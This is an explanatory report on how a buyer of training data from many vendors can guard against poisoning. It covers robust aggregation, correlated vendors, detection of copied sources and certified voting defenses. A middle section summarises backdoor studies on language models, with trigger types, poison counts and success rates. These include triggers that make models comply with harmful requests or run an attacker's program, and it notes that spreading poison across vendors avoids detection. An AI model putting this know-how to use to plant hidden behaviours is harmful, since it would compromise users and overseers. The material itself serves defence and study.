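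Their analysis limits how far a source's gradient can be from the honest average, to ξ (xi) for honest sources and A for poisoned ones. The plain mean then leaves an error of order ε²A², where error is the squared size of the honest gradient that remains when training settles. A robust aggregator's error depends on ξ instead, because the aggregator can treat an unusual honest source as poisoned. When each honest source holds only one class of items and no two hold the same class, A is at most of the same order as ξ, and the mean achieves the best possible rate.

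The next table gives the resulting rates for the buyer's 20 vendors as multiples of ξ², with constants dropped. FABA repeatedly discards the contribution furthest from the average, and centered clipping limits how far any contribution can lie from a reference point.

| Corrupt vendors out of 20 | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | FABA | Centered clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0035 | 0.05 |
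| 4 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 9 | 0.3 |

With one corrupt vendor, the mean, the trimmed mean and FABA are almost tied. The trimmed mean's guarantee gets much worse as ε approaches 1/2, and FABA's does as ε approaches 1/3, while the mean's guarantee doesn't depend on having an honest majority. The simplified rates make the trimmed mean look better than it should, because they omit a factor in the full proof that can be as large as the number of honest sources.

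These rates contain ε², while the rate from Farhadkhani and colleagues contains ε, because the analyses use different measures of variation between honest sources. Farhadkhani and colleagues use ζ², an average, which allows one honest vendor to lie far from the rest. The rates with ε² use ξ, the largest distance from the honest average. In the answer-length example, the honest specialist is 413 words from that average, so ξ is 413, although ζ is only about 100. Then ε²ξ² is about 430 and εζ² is 500, which are the same order of magnitude.

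#### The experiments

Peng and colleagues tested ten sources, one of them poisoned, on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). They divided the images among the sources at random, mildly unevenly, or so that each source held a single class. The poisoned source either changed each label b to 9 − b or replaced it with the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability.

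With softmax regression on the random split, the mean was clearly less accurate than the robust aggregators. On the mildly uneven split, the best methods were FABA and LFighter, a defence that groups the sources' gradients into clusters and discards the suspicious cluster. When each source held one class, every method lost accuracy and the mean lost the least. The same was true for neural networks, where the trimmed mean failed altogether on the single-class split.

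A further test varied how uneven the split was and how many labels the poisoned source flipped, from none to all. On the most uneven split, the mean was the most accurate at all six flipping rates. On the next most uneven, it was the most accurate at every rate except the highest, where the source flipped every label. When no labels were flipped, a robust aggregator had nothing to protect against, so the mean's win there is the Welsh problem without any poisoning.

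If all deliveries are the same size, the mean of the vendors' gradients is the gradient of the merged pool. A buyer who uses the plain mean is therefore ignoring vendor names, and gets the same result whether the wrong labels are in one delivery or spread across all 20. With generalist vendors, the buyer loses most of the protection that whole-source methods offer, but with specialists there may be little protection to lose if wrong labels are the worst corruption.

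Later work supports the finding in a different setting. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) considers participants who train together by exchanging updates with their neighbours, without a central server. A weighted mean can again beat robust aggregators if the participants' data differ greatly and one of three conditions holds:

- poisoned participants make up a smaller share of the whole network than of the honest participants' neighbourhoods
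- the honest participants are not all connected to one another
- the honest participants have few links and many poisoned neighbours.

This does not contradict Farhadkhani and colleagues, who assume that corrupt sources can deliver anything. If a vendor can invent inputs as well as labels, the limit A may be very large, and the mean's guarantee is then useless.

### Planting one behaviour

These results all concern average error, and Farhadkhani and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work. An attacker may want to change only one behaviour and leave the model's performance otherwise intact. One way to do this is with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase.

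Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how much poisoned data a backdoor needs by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model means an implausible number of documents.

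The experiments used language models trained from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Every size was trained on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, a common rule for balancing data against model size. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Training each combination of model size, data amount and poison count three times produced 72 models. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

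The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the text's perplexity, a score for how improbable a sequence of words is. An increase of 50 already means visibly degraded text, and the increase ended above 200 for every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

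Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem guarantees an attacker a minimum amount of damage proportional to its share of the data. Here that minimum would be almost zero, but the actual attack did far more damage.

#### Does the count hold for other behaviours?

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, using a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack was less efficient when many poisoned examples were in the same training step, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour. After at least 1,700 more steps on clean data, the backdoor had weakened but not disappeared.

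Their third set of experiments used data closest to what a vendor sells. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with a trigger and a compliant answer. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 items made little difference to how many poisoned items the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. The Llama models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and standard benchmarks showed no substantial loss of ability. Souly and colleagues note that companies often collect such data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of infiltration less than that of poisoning web pages.

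The number of poisoned items needed depends on the behaviour. Souly and colleagues cite an attack in which Wan and co-workers needed only 100 to give arbitrary phrases a negative meaning in T5, an earlier language model. *SilentCall* (2026) found a much higher threshold for hidden tool calls, in which a model secretly uses one of its software tools. The paper's 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, combined 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples with 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the attack worked at least 90% of the time.

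No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share. The clean data kept the backdoor conditional, and when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour was no longer hidden. An attacker on that model therefore needs about four times as many items as for gibberish, but the requirement is again a number of items rather than a percentage of the data.

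Average performance seems to depend on the fraction of the data that is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites work by Subramanyam and co-workers that adds this fraction to the formulas for predicting a model's loss from its size and its data. Loss averages over all text, while a backdoor concerns very little of it, so the fraction can be the right measure for loss even if a count is the right one for backdoors.

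### A harder target

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, download and run an attacker's program whenever a trigger appeared.

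Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poisoned. All later training used clean data, starting with example conversations and tool use, then people's preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a family of ordinary file paths that the user's own request might contain.

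Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 prompts and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if any attempt contained the malicious command. The table shows the results with 0.1% poison after all the clean training.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file paths | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

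The 92.7% figure is for the best combination of trigger, model size and type of poisoned document. A second type of document did much worse, succeeding with the largest model on 3.2% of prompts with ordinary paths and on none with the rare string.

Clean training didn't remove the backdoor from models that had learned it. For the largest model and ordinary paths, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and unpoisoned models never did. After the initial training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned one, so a buyer who checked only average performance would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

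Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison on the largest model, using the rare string and one training run for each amount. The success rate was 20.0% with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents. The slight rise at the end is probably noise. Although 2,500 documents is ten times the 250 that were enough for gibberish, the agent did not do what the attacker wanted in any of 32 attempts on 98.6% of prompts.

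These experiments can't show whether the number of documents needed for such an attack stays constant as training data grows, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. But they do show that 250 documents is not a universal threshold. The attack grew stronger with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to train any.

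### How many planted items an average can hide

If a fraction α of all items is bad and scattered across vendors, those items add at most α to the error in an estimated proportion. Their effect stays within the whole-source bound of ε/√n as long as α ≤ ε/√n. A pool of N vendors with n items each can therefore contain about ε·N·√n scattered bad items without making the estimate noticeably worse. With 20 vendors and ε = 0.05, that is about √n bad items.

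| Items per vendor (n) | Items in the pool | Bad items the bound tolerates | Bad items per vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 100 | 5 |
| 62,500 | 1.25 million | 250 | 12 or 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 million | 1,000 | 50 |
| 7.7 million | 155 million | 2,800 | 140 |

The last row approximates the amount of data used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model, assuming its clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens. As deliveries grow, the tolerated number of bad items rises from 100 to 2,800, although the guarantee looks stricter because the tolerated share of the pool falls from 0.05% to about 0.002%. The number needed for the gibberish backdoor stays at about 250. Past 62,500 items per vendor, the tolerated number exceeds that, so a buyer could have an excellent estimate of every proportion in the data and still end up with a model that has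 a backdoor.

For a more demanding behaviour that needs about 1,000 examples, as *SilentCall* found, the crossover comes later, at a million items per vendor. The poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' corpus averaged about 200 tokens, and the same arithmetic gives a tolerance of about 5,000 documents of that length. That is more than the 2,500 documents that worked on 1.4% of prompts, but less than the 500,000 or so that worked on 92.7%.

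This comparison is illustrative and proves nothing about training. The bound covers estimates of how common things are and omits constants and logarithms, and the counts come from a few models and behaviours. Nobody has proved a minimum number of items for a backdoor. Voting ensembles, in which several models vote on each answer, offer a different kind of guarantee that does apply to single predictions.

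Poison spread across vendors is harder for the buyer to notice and remove than the same amount from one vendor. In Souly and colleagues' main experiments the training data were in random order, so a model would see much the same mixture whether 250 poisoned items came from one vendor or from 20. In a delivery of 10,000 items, the count of any common type varies by chance by up to about 100. If one vendor supplies all 250 and they are all of one recognisable type, that type's count is clearly too high, and dropping the vendor removes the whole attack. If each of 20 vendors supplies 12 or 13, the extra items are within the normal variation, and dropping any one vendor leaves about 95% of the poison.

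Spreading the items is therefore the better way to plant a behaviour unnoticed if the attacker can get a dozen items into every vendor's delivery, but breaking into 20 vendors would be much harder than corrupting one.

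## What if vendors are compromised together or share upstream data?

If 12 of 20 vendors buy from the same supplier or install the same software, an attacker can reach all 12 with a single break-in. The guarantees for whole-source corruption still hold only if the buyer allowed for this when choosing ε.

### Conspiracies and common causes

Most of the guarantees, including those of Qiao and Valiant and of Aliakbarpour and colleagues, already allow corrupt vendors to collude. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), which concerns training spread over many machines, assumes attackers who know the whole system and can collaborate. A typical theorem guarantees a small error if at most a fraction ε of the vendors is corrupt, whether one hacker compromised them all or a different hacker compromised each.

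The theorem assumes that the share of bad vendors is at most ε. The buyer has to judge whether that is true, and the judgment depends on whether vendors fail independently. Ng and colleagues assume they do. Their lower bound on the squared error includes a term of ε^(N/2), which comes from the event that at least half of the sources are bad. With 20 vendors and ε = 0.1, that term is one in ten billion, which is negligible beside the sampling term, 1/(Nn), of five in a million.

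A common cause can make that event much more likely. Suppose each of the 20 vendors has a 10% chance of being compromised. If the compromises are independent, the chance of ten or more is about 7 in a million. Now suppose 12 of the vendors share a supplier that has a 5% chance of being poisoned, which would compromise all 12. Each of the 12 also has a separate risk of about 5.3%, so its overall chance is still 10%. Ten or more vendors are now compromised just over 5% of the time, about 7,000 times as often. The average number of compromised vendors is two in both cases.

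The next table repeats the calculation for different numbers of vendors that use the supplier, always with a 10% risk per vendor.

| Vendors that use the supplier | Chance that ten or more of the 20 fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 0.06% |
| 7 | 0.7% |
| 9 | 3.4% |
| 12 | 5.0% |

The supplier can be dangerous without reaching a majority of vendors. If it poisons seven of the 20, three unrelated failures among the other 13 bring the total to ten.

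A buyer's own experience could also mislead it. The supplier is sound 95% of the time, and when it is, only 1.4 vendors fail on average. After several good years, the buyer would probably think its vendors were safer than they are.

In the setting Ng and colleagues analyse for normally distributed data, the mean lies between −1 and 1, so a corrupt majority can cause an error of order 1. If that happens 5% of the time, the average squared error is of order 0.05, and its square root is about 0.22, a hundred times the sampling error of 0.0022. Almost all of this error comes from the 5% of cases with a corrupt majority. In the other 95%, the theoretical error bound still holds.

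Their model also restricts the adversary by making the batches independent draws, so corrupt vendors can agree on a plan beforehand but can't react to what the honest vendors deliver. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* examines how much the ability to react matters when the data are single items rather than batches. An adversary who has seen the honest data doesn't force the buyer to collect more data to estimate a mean than one who hasn't. But if the buyer only wants to test whether the mean is zero, and the data have very many dimensions, the adversary who has seen the honest data forces the buyer to collect about 1/ε times as much, or 20 times as much when ε is 5%. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, a similar gap between an adversary whose planted items may depend on one another and Huber's adversary, whose planted items are independent.

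### The cost of planning for more corrupt vendors

A cautious buyer could set ε high. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyzes how this choice affects the error when the buyer uses a robust aggregator. Let k be the number of corrupt vendors the aggregator is designed to withstand and f the actual number. If f is larger than k, the error can be arbitrarily large. For example, if three vendors report ten million, a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest figures still includes a false one.

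If a buyer plans for k corrupt vendors out of N and the actual number, f, is no larger than k, the best achievable squared error is of order k/(N − f − k) times the variance between honest vendors. With 20 vendors, one of them corrupt, that factor is 0.06 if the buyer plans for one corrupt vendor, 0.36 for five and 0.9 for nine. Planning for nine instead of one therefore makes the squared error about 16 times as large in an ordinary year. This is a worst case over everything the honest vendors might deliver, and generalist vendors differ so little that the buyer may not mind the extra error.

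If vendors fail independently, planning for five failures covers about 99% of outcomes. If 12 vendors use the same supplier, planning for nine failures covers only 95%, and no aggregator can withstand ten. The buyer can only make a joint failure less likely, such as by choosing vendors that use different suppliers.

### Poison that looks corroborated

People tend to believe a statement more when several sources repeat it, even if every source copied it from the same place. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009) cite a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy, both of which spread across the web.

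Data vendors draw on common web collections, so the same can happen to a buyer of training data. Suppose 12 of the 20 vendors take in a poisoned document that gives the wrong answer to a question, while the other eight have the right answer from elsewhere. A vote among the vendors returns the wrong answer by 12 to 8. Hiring more vendors doesn't help if 60% of the new ones use the same collection. For Common Crawl, Carlini and colleagues suggested trusting a statement only if many websites make it. That defence has the same weakness if the websites copy from one another.

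A test that compares vendors may discard the honest data and keep the poison. Konstantinov and colleagues' algorithm keeps a vendor if its data resemble those of at least half of the others. Suppose 12 of 20 vendors deliver the same poisoned material. If it makes up a large part of each delivery, each of the 12 resembles the other 11 and passes, while each honest vendor resembles only seven others, so the algorithm discards all the honest data. If the poison is only ten documents per delivery, the deliveries hardly differ, all 20 vendors pass, and the buyer trains on 120 poisoned documents.

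### How shared mistakes reveal copying

Database researchers met this problem when combining facts from many websites. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, start from the observation that a question usually has one true answer and many possible false ones. Two careful websites will often agree because both are right, but they will rarely make the same mistake unless one copied the other or both copied a third.

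Dong and colleagues' model uses the error rate e of an independent source, the number m of possible false answers to each question, and the probability c that a copier copies any one answer. Two independent sources both give the true answer with probability (1 − e)² and the same false answer with probability e²/m. If one source copies the other, a shared false answer becomes much more likely, because the copier repeats each of the original's mistakes with probability c. The table uses e = 0.2, m = 100 and c = 0.8, the values they chose for their test on real data.

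| What the two sources do on one question | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | How much the odds of copying change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same true answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | × 1.2 |
| Give the same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.16 | × 400 |
| Give different answers | 0.36 | 0.07 | × 0.2 |

Suppose the odds that two vendors are dependent start at 1 to 4. Ten shared true answers raise the odds to about 1.5 to 1, but one shared mistake raises them to 100 to 1.

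Using this requires knowing which answers are true, which is what the algorithm is meant to determine, so it alternates between estimating which sources copy and which answers are true. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five websites that list the employers of five researchers. One site is right about everyone, and two others copied from a third that makes several mistakes. A plain vote gets three of the five employers wrong. In the first round, the algorithm assigns a probability of 0.87 that the two most accurate sites copied from each other, because they share three answers. Once it has tentatively identified the true answers, that probability falls to 0.18, because all three shared answers are true. The probabilities for the three sites that share mistakes stay high, and the algorithm gets four employers right. Giving more weight to sites that seem accurate corrects the fifth.

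The algorithm must allow for copying from the first round. If it began with a plain vote, it would accept the copied mistakes as true, and the copiers would then seem to share only true answers.

The algorithm discounts each source's vote by the probability that the source copied from one already counted. If the probability of dependence were 1 for every pair of the 12 poisoned vendors, and c were 0.8, their votes would total 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or about 1.25. The eight honest vendors would easily outvote them.

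Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 listings of computer-science books by 877 online bookstores, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A plain vote gave the right list of authors for 71% of the books. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, and weighting bookstores by estimated accuracy as well raised it to 87%. Weighting by accuracy without discounting copies gave 79%, but in one of their simulations it did worse than a plain vote, because copiers seem accurate when they confirm one another. A vote among only the ten bookstores that others copied most was right for 58% of the books.

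In another simulation, they removed the accurate originals, so many of the copiers shared a source that the algorithm could not see. This is the closest match to vendors that share an upstream supplier, and the results were equally accurate.

#### Where the method fails

Dong and colleagues also tested the method against deliberate fraud. They took 25 sources, only five of them independent, and added one dishonest source with a growing number of copiers, all giving the same false answer to certain questions. The results varied enormously with how the copiers behaved on the other questions:

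- If the copiers copied everything, even 1,000 of them could not change a single answer.
- If the dishonest source got half of the other questions wrong and its copiers copied 80% of its answers, it took about 500 of them to change one answer.
- If they copied only half of the answers, six were enough, because they looked like independent sources.
- If the dishonest source was right about everything else and its copiers copied 80%, four were enough to change one answer, but changing five answers took more than 700.

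A good web collection with a few poisoned documents resembles the accurate source in the last test. The vendors that use it share many true answers and perhaps one false one. If the algorithm accepts the false answer as true, it has no shared mistake from which to detect the copying.

The method also loses power when there are few possible wrong answers. If vendors sort messages into complaints, questions and praise, each message has only two wrong labels. Two independent vendors that both mislabel a message will often choose the same label, so a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by only about 8 instead of 400. Dong and colleagues found that results were also less accurate and less stable with few questions to compare. In one simulation with ten independent sources and nine copiers, the method chose the copied answers when the independent sources were wrong 90% of the time.

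All of this requires several vendors to answer the same questions. If two vendors deliver different documents, a buyer has no answers to compare but could look for shared oddities, such as an unusual misspelling or an identical passage. Dong and colleagues mention a related tool, Moss, which detects plagiarism in computer programs by comparing short sequences of characters.

### When the shared data are clean

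Sharing upstream data weakens the guarantees even if nobody has poisoned anything, because errors that honest vendors share do not cancel when the buyer averages their figures.

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two vendors' averages. The average of N such vendors is only as reliable as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective number of sources. With 20 vendors and ρ = 0.3, it is 20/6.7, or about 3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which applies the formula to panels of AI models, points out that the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.3, even a thousand vendors would count as no more than 3.3.

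If each vendor delivers 10,000 items and the same 3,000 are in every delivery, the correlation ρ between their averages is 0.3, the shared fraction. The sampling error of the overall average then rises from 0.0022 to 0.0058 standard deviations, because the buyer counts each shared item 20 times. A buyer who removes the duplicates still has 143,000 different items, and the error falls to 0.0026. Removing duplicates fails if vendors have reworded the shared items or if the correlation has another source, such as shared annotator instructions.

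Published measurements of ρ for data vendors are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from studies of AI models that judge other models' work, which measure how often two judges are wrong about the same item. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of such judges to check product labels. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, so the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between families, so choosing different families helped only a little, but the panel was still better than any single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven families and found that together they were not meaningfully better than the best one alone. Vendors that use similar models to check their work may likewise miss the same errors.

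The formula treats every pair of vendors as equally correlated, so it can hide a group of vendors that share data, which is the pattern that matters most. Suppose 12 vendors deliver identical data and the other eight are independent. The average correlation over all pairs is about 0.35, and the effective number is 2.6. Twenty vendors that each overlap slightly with all the others could have the same average. One poisoned supplier can corrupt a majority of vendors in the first case, but there may be no such supplier in the second. The effective number therefore measures sampling error, and a buyer can't use it to work out how many corrupt vendors a method will withstand.

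#### Little theory for dependent batches

Theorists have hardly studied robust learning from honest batches that depend on one another. The nearest recent work seems to be *RobustLDS* (2026), on learning linear dynamical systems from corrupted data. Each state in such a system depends on the one before it, so the dependence is across time rather than between sources.

A buyer can repair the argument by hand in a simple case, such as when every honest vendor includes the same 3,000 clean items. Given those items, the other 7,000 in each delivery are independent of the other vendors' items. The honest vendors' averages therefore still cluster, but around a point that is typically about 0.0055 standard deviations from the true mean, because the 3,000 shared items are an imperfect sample. A trimmed mean of the vendors' averages then works as before, with this amount added to its error, and one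 corrupt vendor can still shift the result by only about 0.0005.

The repair works less well if only some vendors share the items, because the honest vendors then cluster around two different points. It also leaves open whether guarantees that require many vendors still hold. Ng and colleagues' guarantee requires the number of vendors to exceed some multiple of about 12 in the running example. Three effective vendors would fall well short, but no theorem shows that the effective number is the right one to use there.

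### One owner behind several names

If one company owns 11 of the 20 vendors and has a 10% chance of being dishonest, the buyer has a 10% chance of facing a corrupt majority, no matter how honest the other nine vendors are.

Any test that compares data can miss this arrangement, because the owner can commission separate work for each name, using different annotators and different web pages. The 11 deliveries would then share no items, ρ would be close to zero, and the effective number of sources would be close to 20. In the opposite case, vendors include the same clean collection, so their data are strongly correlated, but one vendor's dishonesty gives the buyer no evidence about another's.

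If the owner reuses its data across the names, the method of Dong and colleagues might catch it. Their fraud test, with one dishonest source and many copiers, is close to this case, and the copiers failed when they copied everything. But copiers who copied only half of their answers were much harder to catch, and so is an owner who gives each name mostly original work and plants the same few false answers in all of them. A buyer would have to find the common owner through company registers, bank details and contracts, and then count the 11 names as one source.

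## Which certificates survive when the data are divided by vendor or by item?

The guarantees for whole-source corruption limit the error in an average, but a backdoor can leave every average almost unchanged. A certificate proves that a model's answer to one input would stay the same unless an adversary corrupted more than a stated amount of the training data. That amount can be a number of vendors or items, depending on how the buyer divides the data before training.

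### One model per part, and a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. It has three steps:

1. Divide the training set into k parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each item into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided the total by k and used the remainder as the part's number.
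2. Train one model on each part, using only the items in that part.
3. Give every model the same input and return the answer with the most votes. If two answers tie, the one that comes earlier in a fixed list wins.

The hash depends only on the item itself, so adding or removing an item can't move any other item to a different part. One added or removed item therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote. At worst, that model switches from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. The certificate is half the gap, rounded down:

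r = ⌊(a − max(b + t)) / 2⌋

Here a is the number of votes for the winning answer and b is the number for some other answer. The tie-breaking term t is 1 if the other answer would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The maximum is over all other answers. If 14 of 20 models vote "refuse" and 6 vote "answer", r is 4 when ties go to "refuse" and 3 when they go to "answer". In the examples below, ties go to the winner.

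An altered item counts as two changes, because the new version may go into a different part from the old one. If the buyer's dataset already contains r added items, the certificate guarantees that the models would have given the same answer without them, though that answer may still be wrong.

The proof also requires that nothing else connects the parts. Training must be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the items and fixed the random seeds. Their borrowed training recipe rescaled every image using constants from the full training set, so they recalculated the constants for each part. A buyer could make a similar mistake by removing duplicates across vendors before training, since one vendor's items would then affect which of another's remain.

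Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (60,000 training images) and CIFAR-10 (50,000). The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed training images at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
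| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

With k models, the certificate can't exceed k/2, so dividing the data into more parts raises that limit. But each model then sees less data and makes more mistakes, which splits the vote. More parts helped a little on MNIST but hurt on CIFAR-10, where the vote with 1,000 parts was right on fewer than half of the images even without an attack.

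### Vendors or items

The buyer can assign items to models by vendor name instead of by a hash of the content, so that each of the 20 models trains on one vendor's 10,000 items. If the vote is 14 to 6, four vendors can collude and deliver anything without changing the answer, which covers 40,000 bad items. But five bad items, one in each of five deliveries, are enough to void the certificate, because five changed votes would turn 14 to 6 into 9 to 11.

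One bad item would rarely change a model trained on 10,000. Even the simple backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted took about 250 documents. The proof still has to assume that one bad item can change the model, because nobody has shown in general how many it takes.

Suppose the buyer instead hashes the items into 1,000 parts of about 200 each, and the vote is 700 to 300. The certificate now covers 200 added or removed items, or 100 altered ones, anywhere in the pool. It gives no protection against a corrupt vendor, whose items would average about ten per part. The chance that a given part contains none of them is about one in 22,000, so they almost certainly reach all 1,000 models.

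Dividing the data into more parts isn't a practical solution. To certify that removing one vendor's 10,000 items wouldn't change an answer, the buyer would need a unanimous vote across at least 20,000 parts of ten items each.

So a certificate against four vendors doesn't imply one against five items, and a certificate against 200 items doesn't imply one against a single vendor. How the data are divided determines what a certificate counts. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives each model a different set of features (table columns), so its certificate counts corrupted features and allows an adversary to tamper with every training item.

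### Dividing by vendor and then by item

A buyer can cover both kinds of corruption by dividing the data by vendor and then hashing each vendor's delivery into 50 parts. This gives 1,000 models, each trained on about 200 items from one vendor. A corrupt vendor can change at most 50 votes and a stray bad item at most one. If the vote is 700 to 300, the answer is safe from v corrupt vendors and s stray items whenever

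50v + s ≤ 200.

This follows directly from Levine and Feizi's counting argument. The answer could withstand four corrupt vendors alone, one corrupt vendor and 150 stray items, or 200 stray items alone. As before, an altered item counts as two. If six vendors each resell the same ten planted documents, those would count as 60 stray items.

The buyer can divide each vendor's data into more or fewer than 50 parts. The next table assumes that the vote always splits 70% to 30%, so every row tolerates four corrupt vendors if there are no stray items.

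| Parts per vendor | Models | Items per model | Stray items tolerated with no corrupt vendor | Stray items tolerated with one corrupt vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10,000 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 15 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 40 | 30 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 150 |

Assuming a constant 70% favors the lower rows. In Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 tests, cutting the data per model from 1,000 images to 200 lowered a single model's accuracy from 56% to 35%. Models with 200 items each would probably disagree more than models with 10,000, and the smaller voting margin could cancel much of the gain from having more models.

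Dividing by vendor has another drawback if the vendors are specialists. When only one vendor supplies Welsh, 950 of the 1,000 models are trained without any, and they can outvote the 50 that are trained on it. Hashing the whole pool would give every model a few Welsh items, but it would also let the Welsh vendor affect every model.

The certificate also depends on how the votes split within each vendor. Suppose 14 vendors' models all vote "refuse" and the other six vendors' models all vote "answer". Corrupting one of the 14 can move 50 votes, so the "refuse" prediction withstands at most four corrupt vendors. If every vendor's models instead split 35 to 15 for "refuse", a corrupt vendor can move only 35 votes, because the other 15 already favour "answer". The prediction then withstands five corrupt vendors and 25 stray items.

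A buyer that can't afford to train 1,000 models could train one and combine the vendors' gradients with a robust aggregator. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) describes this as source-based learning. It can limit one vendor's influence on training, but it doesn't by itself certify individual predictions.

### Better certificates from the same data

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reduces the worst-case effect of a bad item by using each item in several models. Its method, Finite Aggregation, hashes the data into k × d parts and sends each part to d of k × d models. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, so its accuracy hardly changes, but the buyer has to train d times as many models.

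The extra models help because models that share an item often disagree. Suppose k is 1,000, d is 16, and the 16,000 models vote 70% to 30%. The original method assumes that each bad item moves one vote in 1,000 from the winner to the runner-up. With Finite Aggregation, a bad item reaches 16 known models, and it can't gain the runner-up any votes from those that already vote for it. If every group of 16 split 70:30, the certificate would rise from 200 items to about 285. Real groups vary, and the proof assumes that the adversary picks the groups with the most votes to lose. In tests on three image datasets, the share of images certified as correct rose by up to 4.8 percentage points.

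*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes the vote instead of the training. After a normal vote, the two most popular answers go to a second round, where each model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher. A model that first voted for a third answer is therefore still counted in the second round.

Suppose 20 vendor models label a message, with nine votes for "complaint", six for "question" and five for "praise". In a plain vote, two corrupt vendors can make "question" win by eight to seven, so the certificate covers one vendor. Suppose instead that the top two labels go to a run-off, and that "complaint" would beat either rival by 13 to 7. Two corrupt vendors can no longer change the result, but three can. If one switches its vote from "complaint" to "question" and two switch to "praise", both rivals have seven votes and "complaint" is eliminated with six.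 The certificate must account for elimination in the first round as well as defeat in the second, and here it covers two vendors.

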